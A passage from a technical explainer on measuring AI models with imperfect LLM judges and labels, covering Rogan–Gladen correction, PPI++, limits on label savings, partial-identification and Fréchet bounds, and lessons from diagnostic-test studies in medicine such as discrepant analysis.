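Rogan–Gladen appeals to evaluators who compare many models, because they could measure a judge's error rates once and then correct its scores for every model. Fiedler tested this using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed, then decided whether it led to the correct option. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the accuracy calculated from the key.

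A random third of the questions in each subject served as the trusted set. For the shared version of Rogan–Gladen, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one whose answers people have already labelled. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 |
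| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate trusted sets | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 | +13.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

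In biology, Gemma was the better model, but Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, so an evaluator would have been very confident that Gemma was the worse model.

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for Gemma's J included zero, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma may have carried no information. If both models are assumed to share the same error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so a raw difference of −12.7 becomes about −33 when J is 0.38. This correction assumes that the judge's errors shrank a real difference, so it magnifies any raw difference, even one that the judge created.

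Fiedler derives the bias from borrowed error rates. If model A's true accuracy is θ, and Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on model A minus those on model B, then using B's error rates for A gives

bias in A's accuracy = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J for model B

For Mistral Large in biology, this comes to about −46 points. Gemma's corrected accuracy was 24%, but its true accuracy was 77%, so the borrowed error rates explain most of the 53-point underestimate.

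Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points, and with twice the labels its interval, from +9.0 to +19.5, excluded the true value. The judge probably contributed little to this error. At a J of 0.09, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight, so Gemma's estimate is close to its accuracy on the trusted questions. The two judges also led to nearly the same PPI++ estimates. Gemma seems to have done unusually well by chance, compared with Qwen, on the one-third of the questions used as the trusted set.

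The maths results are more worrying in one respect, because the warning signs were weak. Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma and Qwen were nearly tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). PPI++ correctly found no clear difference.

Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and the difference in J between models, with an interval for each. Fiedler also advises them to say whether the models share a trusted set, and to make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

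However, a judge can seriously distort a comparison between two models even when J is the same for both. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.80 on one model, while on the other its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.90, so that J is 0.70 for both. If both models are right half the time, the judge scores the first at 55% and the second at 45%. Applying the shared correction widens this false gap from 10 points to about 14.

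Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a warning in Fiedler's maths test. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. In engineering, the same judge's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma, which was also clearly different from zero, although the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction there gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. This check can also fail, as it did with Gemma 4 as the judge in maths, where both intervals included zero but the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence.

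A raw comparison can also be nearly right by luck. In law, Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models' accuracy, but by almost the same amount, so its raw difference of +2.5 points nearly matched the true +2.6.

Fiedler's judges had an unusually hard task because they saw neither the answer key nor the model's final answer. A judge that compares answers with a reference should have a much higher J and cause less damage. But judges of harmful responses usually have no reference answer, and several of the judges in earlier sections had low or uneven accuracy.

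### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of true labels an evaluator needs.

They start from the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the true ones. With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ is as precise as human labelling alone would be with

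1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels. No other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. The factor is therefore at most 2.

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge labels 950 of those 1,000 answers correctly. In a very favourable case, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers along with 50 right ones. The squared correlation between its labels and the truth (ρ²) is then 0.47, and each human label used with the judge is worth 1.9 human labels used alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also be correct 95% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

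This result is usually described as a problem for testing models that are more capable than the judge. In a safety test, the model's "score" is the share of its responses that are safe, so the condition holds whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model misbehaves, even if the judge understands every response better than the model does. In the rare-harm example, the judge is wrong on 3% of responses and the model is harmful on 1%, so the limit applies and each human label is worth only 1.25 labels used without the judge. In the example with a 20% harmful rate, the judge is wrong on 6% of responses, so the limit does not apply and each human label is worth about three.

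If the judge makes mistakes less often than the model fails, the limit rises in proportion. A judge that makes mistakes half as often as the model fails could make each trusted label worth up to four, and one that makes them a tenth as often could make it worth up to 20. A judge is most likely to be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

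Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge model could reduce the number of trusted labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' responses. The factor stayed below 2, and often far below it on MMLU, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It rose a little when they used the probability a judge gives to each answer instead of a yes or no. It was then slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, but not when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

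The proof covers yes-or-no labels, unbiased estimates, and trusted items that the evaluator chooses at random. Choosing items more carefully can help, but when Dorner and colleagues sampled separately from different groups of questions, using the judge still rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. Shen and colleagues' method falls outside the proof because it accepts some bias, but the improvements they report are modest.

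Knowing the judge's error rates in advance would remove the limit. The evaluator would need no new human labels and could make the estimate as precise as desired by running the judge on more responses. Evaluators who reuse error rates from another model hope to avoid new labelling in this way. In Fiedler's biology test, doing so would have halved the labelling but led them to conclude, wrongly, that the better model was 33 points worse.

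## What can be concluded when the error can only be bounded?

Correcting a score requires an estimate of the labeller's error rates for the model under test. Sometimes an evaluator has only a limit on the errors. For example, an audit may suggest that at most 3% of the labels are wrong, without showing which ones. With *partial identification*, a method from economics, the evaluator reports every answer that fits both the data and the limit, rather than a single answer that depends on an assumption about how the errors fall.

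### Bounds on a score and on a comparison

If at most a fraction e of a test's labels are wrong, correcting them can change the marks on at most that fraction of the questions, so the true accuracy is within e of the measured accuracy. For example, a model that scores 90% on a test with up to 3% wrong labels has a true accuracy between 87% and 93%.

For two models answering the same yes-or-no questions, many of the errors cancel out. Where both gave the same answer, a wrong label affects both scores equally. Where they gave different answers, correcting the label takes a mark from one model and gives it to the other, which changes the difference between them by two questions. So

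|true difference − measured difference| ≤ 2 × share of questions both mislabelled and answered differently

Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 88% on 1,000 questions, and they disagree on 60 of them. A is marked correct on 40 of those and B on 20. If 3% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all 30 errors could be among the 40 marked in A's favour. Correcting them would leave A with 10 and B with 50, putting B 4 points ahead overall. The scores therefore don't establish which model is more accurate, even though a lead of 40 to 20 would pass an ordinary significance test.

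Now suppose reviewers read the 60 disagreements and find five wrong labels, or 0.5% of all the questions. A's true lead is then between 1 and 3 points, depending on which model those labels favoured. A did better on this test no matter how many of the other 940 labels are wrong, because the models gave the same answers to those questions. If the reviewers had read 60 random questions instead, they would have found about two wrong labels and learned almost nothing about which model did better. To compare two models, auditors should therefore start with the questions on which the models disagree. This doesn't help much with measuring either model's own accuracy, because a wrong label on a question they answered alike still distorts both scores.

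The bound also applies only to these 1,000 questions. If all five errors had favoured A, its corrected lead would be 35 to 25. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can give different answers that are both marked wrong, so reviewers have to read those questions too. In a jailbreak test, a judge labels each model's response separately, so the measured difference between two models can be off by as much as the sum of their shares of wrong labels.

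### Limits on a judge's error rates

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, showed that if the errors of a panel of language-model judges may depend on each other in any way, and nothing limits their error rates, the true rate of harmful responses could be anything from 0% to 100%. This holds however many judges there are and however often they repeat their verdicts. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal. A 95% confidence interval that allowed for every possible pattern of errors would have to run from 0% to 100% at least nine times in ten.

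Lower limits on the judge's accuracy do narrow the range. If its sensitivity is at least L1, its specificity is at least L0, and it flags a share p of responses, the true rate θ satisfies

(p + L0 − 1) / L0 ≤ θ ≤ p / L1

The upper limit holds because harmful responses alone produce a flag rate of at least θ·L1, which can't exceed the total flag rate p. The lower limit holds because the number of false alarms from harmless responses is bounded, so any flags beyond that bound must come from harmful responses.

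Chen and colleagues estimated bounds on the toxicity rate of 1,000 responses that experts had checked, 65.0% of which were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% as toxic. Allowing for sampling error, its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, which put the true rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding two less accurate judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, did not narrow this range. When the calculation used only how many judges flagged each response, and not which ones, the range widened to between 30.8% and 78.8%. Evaluators should therefore keep each judge's labels, not just the vote totals.

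Much of the range's width comes from using only lower limits for sensitivity and specificity. The formula therefore allows for GPT-4 catching every toxic response, even though its measured sensitivity was 79.5%. Adding upper limits of about 83% for sensitivity and 91% for specificity, and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula across both ranges, would narrow the result to roughly 59% to 71%.

### Fréchet bounds

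An evaluator may know how often a classifier says "positive" and how often the truth is positive, but not how often the two coincide. *Fréchet bounds* give the possible range. If the classifier says "positive" at a rate a and the true rate is b, then

|a + b − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − b|

A detector's accuracy is highest when the flagged and harmful responses overlap as much as possible, and lowest when they overlap as little as possible. If a detector flags 300 of 1,000 responses and 400 of the 1,000 are harmful, its accuracy is between 30%, if none of the flagged responses are harmful, and 90%, if all of them are.

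Weak labels can narrow this range. In the invented example below, a keyword search splits the same 1,000 responses into two groups, and the evaluator knows how many in each are harmful.

| | Responses | Truly harmful | Flagged by the detector | Detector is right on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword present | 400 | 360 | 280 | 240 to 320 |
| Keyword absent | 600 | 40 | 20 | 540 to 580 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 780 to 900 |

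The detector's accuracy is now between 78% and 90%. The width of the range in each group is twice the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so weak labels narrow the overall range most when they split the responses into groups that are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless.

A narrow range for accuracy can be useless when harm is rare. If 1% of responses are harmful and a detector flags 3%, its accuracy must be between 96% and 98%, but it might have caught all the harmful responses or none.

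### Evaluating a classifier with weak labels

In practice, evaluators may not know what share of the responses in each group is harmful. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate these shares with a label model, which uses the pattern of agreement between weak labels. They assume that the label model is correct, but make no assumption about how the classifier's answers relate to the truth within each group.

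Searching every possible arrangement of true labels directly would be impractical, so they solve an equivalent problem, known as the dual:

lower bound = max over a of E[ min over y of (g(X, y, Z) + a(y, Z)) − Σ P(y | Z)·a(y, Z) ]

X is an item, Z is its weak labels, and y is a possible true label. The function g is 1 if the classifier's answer for X is y, and 0 otherwise. The number a(y, Z) has a separate value for each possible true label and combination of weak labels. For each item, the formula takes the lowest value of g + a(y, Z) across the possible true labels, then subtracts the average of a(y, Z) under the label model. The sum runs over the possible labels, and E is the average over items.

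With all penalties at zero, the minimum would always fall on a label that makes the classifier wrong, and the bound would be zero. Raising a label's penalty keeps the minimum from falling on that label more often than the label model allows. Any set of penalties gives a valid lower bound, so a computer only has to search for the set that gives the highest one. Swapping the maximum and minimum gives the upper bound. The number of penalties doesn't depend on how complex the items are, so the method works for long texts and images.

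The table shows the bounds and the true accuracy, in percentages, for four text-sorting tasks and two label models. The label models are Snorkel's and FlyingSquid, which uses Fu and colleagues' method of comparing labellers three at a time. The true accuracies differ between the two label models because each helped to train its own classifier.

| Task | Snorkel, bounds | Snorkel, true | FlyingSquid, bounds | FlyingSquid, true |
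| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (news topics) | 42–90 | 76 | 12–61 | 76 |
| TREC (types of question) | 31–70 | 47 | 7–29 | 27 |
| SemEval (relations between nouns) | 36–70 | 56 | 12–14 | 32 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 37–73 | 49 | 5–23 | 46 |

Snorkel's bounds always contained the true accuracy, but they were 34 to 48 points wide. FlyingSquid's bounds failed to contain it on three of the four tasks, and its narrowest range, 2 points wide, was 18 points too low. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the error in the bounds is at most proportional to the error in the label model, but nobody can measure the label model's error without true labels.

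A better label model would not necessarily give narrower bounds. When the team estimated the shares from true labels, the range for AG News was still 46% to 95%, because the weak labels carried too little information about the topic. The ranges were much narrower on some two-class tasks, such as finding spam among YouTube comments. The label models also needed the overall share of each class, which the team calculated from true labels, so the tests were not entirely label-free.

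The team then used the bounds to choose among 8 or 40 versions of a small neural network on each of 14 datasets. On 11 of the datasets, choosing the version with the highest midpoint between its bounds gave a better result than choosing by a test on 100 labelled items, though on six of those the gain was a single point. The larger gains were all on tasks scored by F1, where 100 items may include very few positives. On the YouTube comments, the 100 labels led to a better choice, with 91% accuracy compared with 87%.

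However, treating the label model's probabilities as the truth worked about as well. It led to a version at least as good as the midpoint's choice on 11 of the 14 datasets, and it ranked the full set of versions at least as well on all 14. The bounds therefore added little to model selection. They are more useful for showing when a classifier's accuracy is too uncertain to rely on.

### Imperfect reference tests in medicine

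Medical researchers usually compare a new diagnostic test with the best existing one, called the *reference test*. When the reference test is imperfect, the study measures agreement between the two tests. The preferred terms in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* are then "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a new test's true accuracy when the reference test's error rates are known. In one example, scaled here to 1,000 people, 500 are ill and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it is wrong about 100 people. The two tests disagree about 100 people, 50 of whom are positive only on the reference and 50 only on the new test, so the new test's apparent sensitivity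 is also 90%.

If the new test is right in every disagreement, the disagreements are exactly the reference's 100 mistakes, and the new test is perfect. If the reference is right in every disagreement, the new test made 100 mistakes of its own and repeated the reference's 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Every sensitivity in between also fits the data.

The result depends on how many mistakes the two tests share. In this example, their errors can be independent only if the new test is perfect, in which case its measured sensitivity of 90% makes it look worse than it is. If the new test repeats at least half of the reference test's mistakes among ill people and at least half among healthy people, its true sensitivity is at most 90% and it probably looks better than it is. Two swab tests can easily share mistakes, because neither can detect a virus that isn't on the swab. The same reasoning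 applies when developers compare a new safety judge with an older judge or with fallible human labels.

Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. The manufacturer's studies used a laboratory PCR test as the reference and reported that BinaxNOW missed 8.3% of cases in the interim results and 15.4% in the final results. If PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, BinaxNOW really missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections.

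Of 100 infected people, PCR detects 90, and BinaxNOW detects 84.6% of those, or about 76. If BinaxNOW detects none of the other 10, it misses about 24 people, which gives the upper figure. It could have detected some of those 10, but no more than about four, because few people tested positive on BinaxNOW alone. Both published figures are below this range. The range depends on the assumption about PCR, and if PCR detected 95% of infections, the upper limit would fall to 19.6%.

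An imperfect reference does less harm when researchers compare two new tests. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A similar problem could arise in an AI evaluation if the labels come from a model related to one of those being tested.

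### Re-testing only the disagreements

In *discrepant analysis*, a popular attempt to correct for an imperfect reference, researchers run a third test only on the samples where the new test and the reference disagree, then use its result to decide which was right. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) was an early critique of this method, which many researchers had used to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia.

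The procedure can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it. If the third test agrees with the new test, an apparent mistake becomes a correct result, and if it agrees with the reference, nothing changes. Samples on which the new test and the reference agreed still count as correct, even if both were wrong. Replacing the third test with a coin toss would, on average, halve the new test's apparent mistakes.

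Running a third test only on the disagreements leaves a bias, even if that test is perfect. In the worst case of the 1,000-person example, the new test makes 200 mistakes but disagrees with the reference on only 100 people. The third test would confirm those 100 mistakes and miss the other 100, so the new test would appear 90% accurate when it is 80% accurate.

In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, re-testing the discrepant samples raised the PCR test's sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%, its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%, and its precision from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that gain may be real, because the reference was probably wrong on some samples, but the procedure could not have lowered any of these figures.

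Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that it showed little bias in specificity, but Hadgu (2001) rejected that claim in *Discrepant analysis*. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against the method. The audits that reviewed only a model's marked failures have the same fault.

Checking labels only where two models disagree does not bias the comparison, because a wrong label on a yes-or-no question they answered alike affects both scores equally. Discrepant analysis compares a new test with the reference itself, so checking only the disagreements misses the mistakes they share, which are the ones researchers need to find.

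### How much bias would overturn the result?

Evaluators who can't defend a particular limit on the errors can try several and report where the conclusion changes. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, which is unrelated to a labeller's sensitivity.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for evaluating software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers use arrest records to test such software for racial bias, but an arrest is only a proxy for an offence, and the gap between arrests and offences may differ across racial groups. The method recalculates the software's apparent bias under different assumptions about that gap. According to *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021), it covers false-positive rates, false-negative rates and precision. On two real datasets,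 Fogliato and colleagues found that even a small bias in the labels could call the original conclusions into question.

The same approach works for the earlier example, in which a judge flagged 5.9% of model A's responses and 4.7% of model B's. If the judge's false-alarm rate were just over one percentage point higher on A than on B, the models could be equally harmful. To rule out a gap of that size, people would have to read well over 2,000 harmless responses from each model. An evaluator who hasn't done this can still report the tipping point, so readers can judge how plausible such a gap is.

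*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that detects strokes in head scans, recalculated the software's accuracy under a range of assumed error rates for the radiologists who provided the reference labels. Their assumed sensitivity ranged from 95% to 99% and their specificity from 97% to 99.9%. The researchers also drew 50,000 random pairs of error rates and discarded any that implied a negative number of patients. If a large share were discarded, that would suggest the assumed error rates didn't fit the data. The calculation assumes that the radiologists' errors were independent of the software's, so it can't show the effect of scans that mislead both.

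### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds are pessimistic. In the comparison of 90% with 88%, the worst case requires all 30 label errors to fall among the 40 questions that A won, which is very unlikely unless a systematic cause concentrated them there. Bounds that leave the order of the models unsettled are therefore not evidence that the models are equal. But systematic errors do occur, so an evaluator who reports a narrower range has to justify the assumption behind it.

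Whether bounds are narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a judge flags 3.9% of a model's responses as harmful and catches at least 90% of the harmful ones. The true rate of harmful responses is then at most 4.3%, however many of the flags are false alarms. This shows that the rate is below 5%, but not whether it is below 1%.

Evaluators can often narrow the range by collecting one more piece of information. For models A and B, we can't tell which is more harmful from the judge's flags alone. Suppose the judge labelled 10,000 responses from each, and people read the roughly 1,060 that it flagged. Given the true rates in that example, they would find 90 harmful responses from A and 180 from B. If the judge catches at least 90% of harmful responses from either model, A gave between 90 and 100 harmful responses and B between 180 and 200. B is therefore more harmful, although the judge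 flagged more responses from A.

This conclusion holds as long as the judge catches more than half of A's harmful responses, since A's total is then below 180. The judge doesn't have to be equally sensitive to both models. The HarmBench classifier caught 64% of harmful responses even when they were rewritten as stories, but Qwen2.5-7B caught only 17% of the harmful responses in Gao's study. With a judge like Qwen2.5-7B, A could have given more than 500 harmful responses, and reading the flagged ones wouldn't show which model gave more.
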